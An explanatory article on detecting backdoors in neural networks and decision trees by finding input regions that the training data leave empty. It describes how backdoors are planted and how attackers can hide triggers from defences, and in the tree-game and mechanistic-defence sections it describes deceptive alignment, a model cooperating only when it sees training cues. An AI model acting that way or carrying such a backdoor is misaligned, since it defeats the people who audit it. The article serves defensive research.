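# Detecting neural network backdoors by locating regions unsupported by training data

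## What a backdoor is and what the defender has

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden change that makes the network behave differently when an input carries a trigger and normally otherwise. The trigger can be one specific input, or a feature that an attacker can add to many inputs, such as a sticker on a road sign. Ordinary testing seldom exposes a backdoor because test inputs seldom carry the trigger. A defender who has both the network and its training data can also divide the space of possible inputs into regions, count the training examples in each, and treat the network's behaviour in the empty regions as suspect. The network had no training examples there, so its behaviour must come either from generalising from other regions or from somebody's deliberate design. No single published paper appears to describe the whole method, which combines ideas from learning theory, backdoor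 detection and cryptography.

### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. The training set is a finite sample from the training distribution, which gives the probability of each kind of ordinary input. A collection of road photographs may include thousands of plain stop signs but none with a flower stuck on it, even though such a sign could exist.

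Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what became the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They then added copies with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and relabelled the stop signs in those copies as speed limits. The resulting network averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy on clean photographs, against 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor, and classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with yellow squares as speed limits. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

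This network loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which probably wouldn't make anyone checking it suspicious. Gu and colleagues set two requirements for the attacker, and the first is to pass this kind of check. The buyer accepts a network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some target a*, so the backdoored network must reach a* too. Second, for every input x that has a secret yes-or-no property P, written P(x) = 1, the backdoored network must return a different label from the one an honest network would return.

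The two requirements push the trigger away from ordinary data. If P held for many everyday inputs, accuracy would drop and the buyer would refuse the network. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of their triggers, after verifying that this corner is always dark in clean images. When they trained the network to mistake one chosen digit for another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by whole categories of unusual image rather than by a sticker. There, the attacker likewise picks trigger inputs that overlap little or not at all with the ordinary task, because overlap would hurt performance on it. This incentive is the reason for searching where training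 data are absent, but it doesn't guarantee that the trigger lies there, because a trigger only has to be rare among ordinary inputs, not completely absent.

### Planted and poisoned backdoors

A model learns a poisoned backdoor from trigger examples that the attacker placed in the training set, which the defender later inspects. A planted backdoor comes from altering the model or its training procedure, and the defender's training set contains no trigger examples.

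A search for regions without training examples can miss a poisoned backdoor, because the training data contains examples of its trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that the most common poisoning rates in the literature are 1 and 5 per cent. One per cent of a set the size of the traffic-sign collection is 86 photographs. A defender who treated stop signs with yellow squares as a separate region would count 86 examples in it and not flag it as empty. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, mention successful attacks at a rate of only 0.005 per cent, which would still put 50 examples into a training set of a million. To detect a poisoned backdoor, the defender needs other evidence, such as a comparison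 with models trained on the same data.

Whether a backdoor counts as poisoned or planted depends as much on the defender's copy of the data as on the attacker's technique. The yellow-square network learned from doctored photographs, but Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who sends a dataset and a network design to an outside trainer and gets finished weights back. The trainer may add examples, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, while the customer's own copy of the data stays clean. For that customer the yellow square is a planted backdoor, and their data has no examples in the region of stickered stop signs.

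In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish attackers who can modify only the dataset from "training-level adversaries" who control the training run. They also note an extreme case in which the attacker creates a backdoor just by reordering the training examples, so the dataset contains exactly the same items an honest trainer would use. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in the architecture itself, for instance in a malicious activation function, which also need no doctored data.

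### An empty leaf

The method needs a division, a rule that assigns every possible input to exactly one region. A region's support is the number of training examples that fall in it, and a region with zero support is unsupported.

A decision tree is the simplest way to divide inputs into regions. An invented classifier, for example, sorts photographs of signs into "stop" and "other" by asking three yes-or-no questions. Each photograph starts at the root of the tree, takes one branch at every question and ends in a leaf, which holds the answer. Three questions give eight leaves, and each leaf is a region. The training set has 40 photographs, which fall into the leaves as follows.

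| Mostly red? | Eight-sided? | Yellow square? | Support | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 14 | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | other |
| yes | no | no | 6 | other |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | other |
| no | yes | no | 2 | stop |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | stop |
| no | no | no | 14 | other |
| no | no | yes | 2 | other |

One leaf has no examples, and its answer, "other", looks wrong because a red, eight-sided sign with a yellow square on it is still a stop sign. An attacker may have written that answer into the leaf. Or the leaf may be an ordinary gap, an unsupported region that exists because data are finite or such inputs are rare.

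A defender cannot tell from the count alone whether a leaf is empty because of a careful attacker or by chance. If stop signs with yellow squares make up one photograph in 50, a random sample of 40 misses all of them with probability (49/50)^40, or about 45 per cent. If they made up an eighth of all photographs, the probability would be (7/8)^40, or about 1 in 200. An empty leaf is therefore good evidence only that its inputs are uncommon.

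The wrong answer is also weaker evidence of an attack than it looks, because an honest learning procedure has to put some label in an empty leaf. If it uses the most common label in the training set, it chooses "other", since 23 of the 40 photographs are "other" and 17 are "stop". The honest tree is then identical to the attacked one. If it copies the neighboring leaf, which differs only in lacking the yellow square, it chooses "stop", and the "other" in the table becomes hard to explain without an attack. So a defender who knows how the developer trained the model can infer more than one who has only the finished tree and the counts.

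Real networks also go wrong without any attacker. Reese and colleagues report "natural trojans", exploitable faults that come from shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. These faults differ from ordinary gaps because the training data supports them, but they make bad behaviour weaker evidence of an attack.

### Judging the model or judging the input

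Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without a particular input to examine. Runtime detection means deciding whether a particular input activates a backdoor. The static question may have no answer for the tree above, as the two identical trees show. But the defender can easily write a runtime rule that flags every photograph that reaches the empty leaf, so that a person can look at it. If the leaf is a harmless gap, the downside is that someone checks an uncommon photograph unnecessarily.

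Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* recommends the same shift, which it calls dynamic detection, arguing that a defender who recognises a trigger as it arrives can compensate for it. The paper that post explains, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), formalises runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender.

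To read the leaves off the tree, the defender needs white-box access, which means access to the model's full description, including all its weights. Abad and colleagues also include the training data in the term. The distinction matters because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually lacks the training data. White-box access alone does not make static detection possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, both construct backdoors that stay hidden from a defender who has every weight.

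### Who really holds the training set

The simplest case is a developer auditing its own model. Christiano and colleagues consider this case when they discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are cues that it is in training and to stop cooperating when the cues are missing. Inputs without those cues act as the trigger. In that situation, they write, people can observe the whole training process, including the dataset, and this "may be enough information for us to detect the trigger" even if the model's workings are unreadable. They offer this as a hope but don't prove it. In support, they observe that a defender could easily find the trigger in their own worst-case construction if the defender had the secret key used to build it, though a key is a far more direct clue than training examples.

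In another setting, a client supplies the data and pays someone else to do the training. Goldwasser and her co-authors describe a bank that outsources its loan classifier to a possibly malicious provider. Jia and colleagues consider a client who uploads a dataset to a cloud company and cannot verify that the company trained on that dataset and nothing else. In Berta and colleagues' version, the client is a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer, provides a clean dataset and a full training recipe, and tests the returned model. Of all the realistic settings, this one suits the counting method best, because the client has the data the model should have learned from, and that copy lacks any trigger examples the contractor added. But Berta and colleagues point out that a provider usually cannot reproduce a training run exactly, so a difference between the returned model and the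 client's own attempt is weak evidence of tampering.

The remaining case is a laboratory that keeps reliable records of everything its models train on. This is less common than it sounds, because a large training run draws on many sources over a long period, and an insider or a hacker might add data that no record shows. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who use such data to give a powerful AI system a secret loyalty. Under its "Plan A", companies prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit the trained model, and track all the training data in a tamper-proof way. "Plan B" drops the tracking, and "Plan C" keeps only the audits. The author suspected in January 2026 that frontier AI companies were at Plan C, but thought it more likely than not that Plan A would be in place by the time these attacks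 could be catastrophic, because AI would by then have sped up the engineering. Official guidance also supports tracking. *AI Data Security*, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, recommends cryptographically signed, append-only ledgers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

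Complete records would make the counting method's counts trustworthy, but they could also make some backdoors harder for it to detect. With no unrecorded data to use, an attacker who works through data would be pushed towards recorded examples, which give the trigger region support. Forethought also raises the possibility that an attacker might train in a password using data that seem innocuous. If none of those data contained the password, its region would be empty even though the attack came through the dataset.

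Most research on backdoor defence assumes that the defender has less to work with. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that nearly 60 per cent of the defences work after training, when the defender has had no part in producing the model. The standard assumption is that the defender has a clean holdout set, a trusted sample of ordinary inputs that the model never trained on. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the usual reasons for doing without the training data: the user of a phone app never sees it, and the data behind an old system may be lost. Reese and colleagues designed their programme for the same situation, in which visibility into the training data is "often limited or entirely absent". *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes even less access, giving the defender a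 small set of clean samples and permission to run the model but not to look inside it.

Many defences assume the defender has clean training data, which Abad and colleagues call unrealistic when models spread to large communities of users, such as through Hugging Face repositories. The criticism is fair for downloaded models, but it has little force when the defender is the developer or a client who wrote the dataset. Their suggested substitute, fresh samples from the same distribution as the training data, would not rescue the counting method. A holdout set can show that a kind of input is rare, but not that the model never trained on it. A region with no holdout examples may have had many training examples, and the method's whole reason for suspecting a region is that it had none.

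## Counting training examples in each region of a decision tree

Counting is simplest in a decision tree because each leaf is already a region. Christiano and colleagues proved that a closely related test works for decision trees, at least when every input is equally likely.

### The procedure

The defender sends every training example down the tree and adds one to the count of the leaf where it stops. Each leaf's final count is its support, and the counts add up to m, the size of the training set.

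For static detection, the defender lists the leaves with a count of zero, reads the conditions on the path to each one, and judges whether the leaf's answer makes sense. In the road-sign tree, the conditions on the path to the empty leaf are "mostly red, eight-sided, yellow square", which describe the trigger in plain words. For runtime detection, the defender keeps the table of counts, looks up the count of the leaf each new input reaches, and flags the input if the count is below a chosen threshold. Each check requires one run of the tree and one lookup.

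The machine-learning library scikit-learn provides two ways to count the training examples in each leaf. Its "apply" method returns the leaf that each input reaches, and the saved tree includes an array with the number of training examples at each node, according to scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure*. A defender who suspects tampering should recount with "apply" rather than trust the array, because an attacker who edited the tree could have edited the array too. An attacker can edit a tree without retraining it. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a research tool that can insert a backdoor by changing a tree's saved structure directly.

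This kind of software chooses each question by looking at the training examples that have reached that point. A setting described in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guarantees a minimum number of examples in every leaf, and even a minimum of one rules out empty leaves. So if the defender finds an empty leaf, the tree came from different data or a different procedure, or somebody edited it. The road-sign tree could have an innocent empty leaf only because it asks the same three questions about every photograph, whatever the data look like. Some older procedures, such as ID3, can also leave branches empty because they make a branch for each value of a category.

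An attacker who can read the training set may be able to avoid a count of zero by shaping the trigger's leaf so that it also contains one or two unusual training examples. The defender can also flag leaves with very few examples, but this causes more false alarms.

### What an empty leaf proves

Suppose the tree is fixed before the training examples are drawn, and the examples are independent draws from the training distribution. Let p be the probability that an ordinary input reaches a particular leaf. One example misses the leaf with probability 1 − p, so all m examples miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. This is at most e^(−pm), so the chance that the leaf stays empty falls exponentially as the training set grows.

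When a leaf is empty, the defender needs an upper limit on p. The usual choice is the value of p at which the leaf would have only a 5 per cent chance of being empty. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m). Medical researchers use the same formula to put an upper limit on the true rate of a side effect that none of their patients has had, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/m. For the 40 road-sign photographs, the exact limit is 7.2 per cent and the approximation gives 7.5 per cent. For 10,000 examples, both give 0.03 per cent. With a training set of that size, an empty leaf is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary inputs reach it.

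The 3/m rule works for a single leaf that the defender picked in advance. It becomes unreliable when the defender scans a large tree and applies it to whichever leaves are empty. Suppose 1,000 of a tree's leaves each receive an input with probability 0.0005. With 10,000 training examples, each of these leaves stays empty with probability 0.0067, so about seven of them will be empty. The rule would wrongly put the probability of each of those seven below 0.0003.

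To cover all the leaves at once, the defender can use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Abernethy and Liu (2015), in *PAC Guarantee for Infinite Sets and Growth Function*, use it to show that a learner is unlikely to settle on a bad rule that happens to fit its sample. The same steps work for leaves. If a tree has s leaves, each one with probability above q stays empty with probability less than e^(−qm). The chance that any of them stays empty is then less than s × e^(−qm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for q gives

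q = ln(s/δ)/m.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the training set reaches every leaf whose probability is above ln(s/δ)/m. With m = 10,000 examples, s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, this limit is ln(100,000)/10,000, or about 0.00115. There is then a 99 per cent probability that every leaf that catches more than 1 in 870 ordinary inputs has at least one training example. Covering a thousand leaves instead of one raises the limit only about fourfold, from 0.0003 to 0.00115.

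Deep trees need more examples because they can have more leaves. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the number of examples needed to fill a tree doubles with each extra level. A full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves. If an example were equally likely to land in any of them, by the formula it would take about 19 million examples to be 99 per cent sure that no leaf stayed empty.

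This analysis assumes that the tree was chosen before the data, which is rarely true. An honest learner fits the tree's questions to the training examples, and an attacker who has seen the examples can put a leaf exactly where there are none. A larger union bound handles both cases, though Abernethy and Liu don't apply it to trees. If inputs have n yes-or-no features, a leaf can require "yes" for a feature, require "no", or ignore it, so there are at most 3^n possible leaves. Replacing s with 3^n gives a limit of (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/m. With 20 features, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0027. It holds for every leaf of every possible tree on those features, including one an attacker chose after seeing the data. The limit becomes useless when there are too many features, and with 10,000 examples and 10,000 features it is above 1.

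### Removing leaves that clean data never reach

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) used leaf counts to defend against backdoors in software that classifies network traffic as attacks or harmless connections. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, on doctored data. The forest learned to classify attacks as harmless whenever there were slight variations in a header field that rarely changes within an ordinary connection, and this backdoor worked essentially every time.

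The researchers then ran clean validation data through the forest and removed leaves, starting with the least used. On one dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, while accuracy on ordinary traffic was still above 99 per cent after they had removed 90 per cent of the leaves. The method worked even with a hundredth of the validation data. On another dataset, the backdoor still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary traffic that resembles the trigger. The count can't separate ordinary inputs from triggered ones when both reach the same leaf. The field varied in 965 of 2.3 million connections in the second dataset, but in only 7 of more than 2 million in the first.

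The same study applied the idea to a neural network by removing the neurons that clean data activated least, but the backdoor remained. Most neurons seemed to contribute to both normal and backdoored decisions, whereas a leaf in a tree handles only the inputs that reach it.

Unlike a single tree, a forest gives an answer that depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches, and most combinations can be empty of training examples. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) counted the possible combinations for a small model that predicts Californian house prices from eight features. Its eight trees, each at most five questions deep, had 385,214 possible combinations, and the dataset had 20,600 examples. At least 94 per cent of the combinations must therefore be empty, so a defender who flagged every input that reached an empty combination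 could flag many ordinary inputs.

Devos and colleagues replace the count with a distance. They compare a new input with the training examples that the model classified correctly and gave the same label, and find the example that shares a leaf with the input in the most trees. The distance is the number of trees in which the two reach different leaves, and they flag the input if this number is high. They designed the test for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an unmodified model, and it detected them better than the other methods they tested.

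They did not test it on backdoors, and some backdoors would probably evade it. Many of these models add up a number from each tree, so an attacker could plant a single leaf with a number large enough to decide the total. An input that reached that leaf might differ from a training example in only one tree, so the distance between them would be very small. Counting examples separately in each tree would still show that the planted leaf is empty, so a defender with a forest has reason to run both tests.

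### The backdoor game

The counts show how rarely training examples reach a leaf, but a rarely reached leaf may be harmless. A proof that rarity can expose a backdoor must specify what the attacker is allowed to do. Christiano and colleagues specify this with a game about functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows how the defender's test works, chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f. The function must belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees with at most s leaves.
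2. The trigger t is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by how likely they are.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or g with the trigger. The defender must accept the honest pair and reject the backdoored pair.

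The defender can read the function's full description and draw random inputs labelled by that function. A class of functions is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some test wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful test must win more often.

The limit ε has the same purpose as the buyer's accuracy target in *BadNets*. Unlike the counting method, the game involves no training set. The function being tested labels the defender's random examples, so those labels could include the backdoor's wrong answers.

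Under the rules, the attacker can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the defender couldn't detect backdoors in general. Alignment Research Center explains that the attacker could pick two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender couldn't tell from the functions which one had the backdoor.

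The order of the steps also matters. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that resemble combination locks. Each lock returns 1 for a single secret string and 0 for every other string, and all strings are equally likely. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original lock, they could choose one that opens on the trigger, then make a backdoored version that opens on some other random string instead. This removes the original's special case at the trigger, and the two locks differ on only two strings. Whichever lock and string the defender receives, they look like a random lock and a random string that almost certainly doesn't open it, so no test can beat guessing.

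Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to a lock first. The random trigger almost certainly fails to open that lock, so the backdoored lock must open on it. The defender can then win by trying the string on the lock and rejecting the pair if the lock opens, because an ordinary random string would open it with probability only 1 in 2^n.

### Why the trigger ends in a deep leaf

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win by checking only the depth of the leaf that the input reaches, provided that all n-bit inputs are equally likely. The depth is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way to that leaf.

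A leaf at depth k fixes the values of k input bits and leaves the others free. The inputs that reach it form a subcube. Each fixed bit halves the size of this subcube, so a random input reaches the leaf with probability 2^(−k).

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf of depth j in the original tree and a leaf of depth k in the backdoored tree. An input reaches both leaves exactly when it matches the trigger on every bit that either leaf fixes. The two leaves fix at most j + k distinct bits, so the inputs that reach both form a subcube with probability at least 2^(−(j + k)).

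Each tree gives the same answer everywhere in a leaf. Throughout the overlap, the original tree gives the answer it gives on the trigger, and so does the backdoored tree. Those two answers differ, so the trees disagree on every input in the overlap. The rules allow them to disagree on at most a fraction ε, which means that

2^(−(j + k)) ≤ ε, and so j + k ≥ log2(1/ε).

At least one of the two leaves must therefore have a depth of ½ log2(1/ε) or more. Call this depth d.

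Because the trigger is random, the deep leaf is likely to be in the backdoored tree. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger existed, so the trigger reaches each leaf of that tree with the same probability as any other random input. Each leaf at depth d or beyond has a probability of at most 2^(−d), which equals √ε, and the tree has at most s leaves, so the trigger lands in a deep leaf of the original tree with probability at most s√ε. Otherwise, j is less than d, so k is greater than d.

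The defender rejects any input whose leaf is deeper than d. This test misses the trigger only if the trigger's leaf in the original tree had a depth of d or more, which has probability at most s√ε. It raises a false alarm only if an ordinary input reaches a leaf deeper than d in the original tree, which also has probability at most s√ε.

With s = 1,000 leaves and ε = 2^(−40), d is 20, and the chance of error is at most 1,000 × 2^(−20), or about 0.001. If the original tree reads only three bits on the trigger, the backdoored tree must read at least 37. The published proof starts from a chosen error δ and derives the depth from it. For 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects at depth 17 or more, and the guarantee covers backdoors that change fewer than one input in 10 billion.

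The guarantee only helps against extremely rare triggers. With 1,000 leaves, the error bound s√ε falls below 1 only when the backdoor affects fewer than one input in a million. The guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor that affects one input in a thousand, though ordinary testing is more likely to find one that common.

The proof also fails if the attacker can choose the trigger. Suppose an honest tree works as an emergency stop, reading 40 bits and returning 1 only if all of them are on. An attacker replaces it with a tree that returns 0 for every input. This changes the output for only one input in 2^40, but that input is the emergency. It now ends in a leaf of depth zero, so the depth test accepts it. Counting wouldn't help either, because every training example reaches the same leaf. Both tests are designed to detect an added special case, and this attacker has deleted one. The theorem doesn't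 have to cover this attack because a random trigger would almost never be the emergency input.

### From depth to counts

The depth test uses no data because, when all inputs are equally likely, the depth of a leaf gives its exact probability. Counting examples would be slower. A defender would need about 3 million examples, none of them reaching a given leaf, to be 95 per cent confident that the leaf's probability was below 2^(−20).

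On real data, a shallow leaf can be rare and a deep one common. When two leaves were used equally rarely, Bachl and colleagues removed the shallower one first, on the assumption that a handmade backdoor needs fewer rules than ordinary traffic does. The theorem would suggest the opposite order, but this one removed the backdoor considerably earlier in the process. The two results are compatible because the header field hardly ever varies in real traffic, so a single test of it can separate the trigger from almost everything else. With uniform inputs, a yes-or-no test of one bit only splits the inputs in half. In both the theorem and the experiment, few ordinary inputs reach the trigger's leaf, and counting measures this.

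Counting therefore naturally extends the depth test to other distributions, with the share of training examples in a leaf replacing 2^(−k). Christiano and colleagues note that their proof needs uniform inputs or at least a product distribution, in which the bits are independent but each may favor on or off. For a product distribution, the probability of the overlap is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities. The rest of the argument then works as before if the defender rejects inputs whose leaf has a probability of √ε or less, which the defender can estimate from the counts.

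The proof does not automatically apply to correlated inputs, such as photographs or traffic records, because the probability of the overlap can then be far lower than that product. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests exist for other functions that are constant on each region, "perhaps even in the non-uniform setting", but they don't prove it. For most real data, the case for counting rests on experiments like the one on network traffic and on an analogy with the theorem.

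### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call the depth test a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer on the given input, without running it on any others. Their general-purpose defence for the game instead learns a substitute function from samples and compares the two functions' answers. Counting is between the two. It uses the leaf that the input reaches, but the defender has to run the tree on the whole training set to know whether that leaf is unusual.

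Christiano and colleagues hope for more mechanistic defences because of deceptive alignment. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a substitute in a similar way might produce another. A mechanistic test could instead look for the part of the model that detects when the model is no longer in training, since this part would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

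The obvious way to extend the idea beyond trees is to check whether each part of a computation is doing something unusual. Thomas Read found an example in which this fails. It uses Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and" and "or" operations called gates. With four bits, the honest formula returns 1 when the third and fourth bits are both on. The backdoored formula also returns 1 on 1110, and the obvious way to write it is

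(x1 and x2 and x3) or (x4 and x3).

The first bracket checks for the trigger. In a version with 40 bits, it would check that the first 39 are all on, which happens for one random input in 2^39, so a defender who measured how often each part returned 1 would notice it. But the attacker can write the same function as

((((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3).

This formula gives the same answers but has no separate part that recognises the trigger. Every gate in the nested version receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, however many bits there are, so the trigger doesn't give any gate an unusual input. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before measuring it. For circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast test can reliably win the game under standard cryptographic assumptions. Rearranging a decision tree doesn't help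 the attacker in the same way, because with uniform inputs and a random trigger, any tree of limited size that meets the rules must almost always send the trigger to a deep leaf.

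## How to divide a neural network's input space

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves, so a defender who wants to count the training examples in each region must first choose how to divide the input space. One option is to group inputs by which of the network's internal units they switch on, but this division is so fine that almost every new input falls in a region with no training examples. Practical methods use coarser divisions, each of which ignores some differences between inputs that a backdoor could use.

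### Linear regions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists the state of every unit, with 1 for on and 0 for off. This pattern is the network's closest equivalent to a path through a decision tree.

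With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches between on and off along a straight line. With more inputs, the boundary is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line. All inputs that share an activation pattern make up one region. Within a region, each unit either always outputs zero or always passes on its total, so the network's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Researchers therefore call these linear regions. Unlike a decision tree leaf, which gives a single answer, a linear region can contain several labels because the weighted sums vary within it.

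*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives an example with two inputs and three units. The first two units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and the third switches on when the sum of their outputs is more than 1. Three units could have eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur here, because the third unit can't be on when the other two are off. The first two units divide the plane into four parts along two crossing lines. The third unit's boundary bends where it crosses those lines and divides three of the four parts in two.

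### Why the activation pattern is too fine

For one layer of units on two inputs, the regions are the pieces into which straight lines cut a plane. The first line makes two pieces. Each later line can cross all the earlier ones, and it adds one more region than the number of lines it crosses. A hundred lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 5,051 regions.

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) extends this argument to any number of inputs. A layer of m units on n inputs has at most

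C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. With 100 units and two inputs, this is 1 + 100 + 4,950, which again gives 5,051. But an image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. The sum then includes every possible choice of units, so the limit is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Every on/off pattern can occur.

According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), a single layer with random weights reaches this limit for any reasonable way of drawing the weights. Deeper networks can have many more regions than a single layer with the same number of units, although the average number before training has an upper limit that doesn't depend on depth.

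A vast number of regions is a problem only if ordinary inputs are spread across many of them. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they are, using several kinds of network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. If n examples fall into m different regions, the redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, which is zero when every example has its own region. The ratio was almost zero in nearly every case. It was high only for very narrow networks, and it fell towards zero as their width increased.

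Nearly all the test images, which the networks had not trained on, were also alone in their regions. So a defender who used the full activation pattern would find a support of zero for nearly every new input, with or without a trigger.

By contrast, when He and colleagues drew inputs at random from a ball instead of using real images, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8 in the small networks they tested. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around real data but changes distant ones much less. An ordinary photograph can therefore have a region to itself while many meaningless inputs share one, so a region's size is a poor guide to whether its inputs are suspicious.

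### Comparing patterns in one layer

The defender can make the division coarser by looking at only one layer and allowing small mismatches. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) does this to check whether a network's decision has any precedent in its training data. Of the methods here, this is the closest to looking up a leaf's count.

One monitoring method runs the training images through the trained network and records the pattern of unit states that each image produces in a layer near the output. For each label, it stores the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. When the network labels a new image, the monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for that label. The pattern has support if it is within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of units whose states differ) of a stored one.

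The researchers tested a monitor for stop signs on German traffic-sign photographs. They monitored the 21 units, a quarter of the layer's 84, that most influenced the decision.

| Mismatched units allowed | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Exact matching flagged a third of the images even though the network misclassified only 3.27 per cent. Allowing up to three mismatches made the alarms much rarer and more informative, but it also made the division far coarser, because each stored pattern then covers 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 patterns, including itself.

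Cheng and colleagues were looking for ordinary mistakes and did not test backdoors. A monitor near the output can miss a backdoor because, by the last layers, a stop sign with a yellow square may produce the same pattern as the many speed-limit signs in the training images. An earlier layer is more likely to preserve the difference, but it also preserves differences in lighting and background that make ordinary photographs look new. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that such monitoring methods are largely generic and leave open which layer to watch.

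### Measuring support one unit at a time

A defender can avoid storing a huge number of patterns by recording each unit separately. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that stores the lowest and highest value each unit reached on the training data. A new input has support if every unit's value falls within that unit's range. The ranges are easy to store, but they don't record which values occurred together. If two units often had high values in training but never at the same time, the monitor would still accept a trigger that raised both within their ranges.

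*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaces the range with a histogram. It records how often the training data put each unit in each state, where a state combines the unit's output with its influence on the decision. A unit scores 1 if its state is common and less if its state is rarer, and the input's score is the average over all units. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, the method wrongly accepted 18 per cent of images from other datasets on CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100.

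Those tests used unfamiliar images, not backdoors. An image from another dataset can disturb many units at once, whereas a trigger may need only a few. In a layer of 1,000 units, a single unit in a state that never occurred in training lowers the average score by only 0.001. Using the lowest score instead would catch that unit but raise more false alarms, because at least one unit is often in a rare state.

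### Units that ordinary data leave inactive

The simplest test for a single unit is whether ordinary inputs ever activate it. Gu and colleagues noticed that their yellow-square trigger activated units that stayed inactive on clean photographs. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found the same with a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses and a speech backdoor triggered by a noise.

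Their defence runs clean validation inputs through the network and records the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer, a layer that detects local features in an image or sound. It then removes units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far. Here, a unit's support is its average output on clean inputs, not a number of examples.

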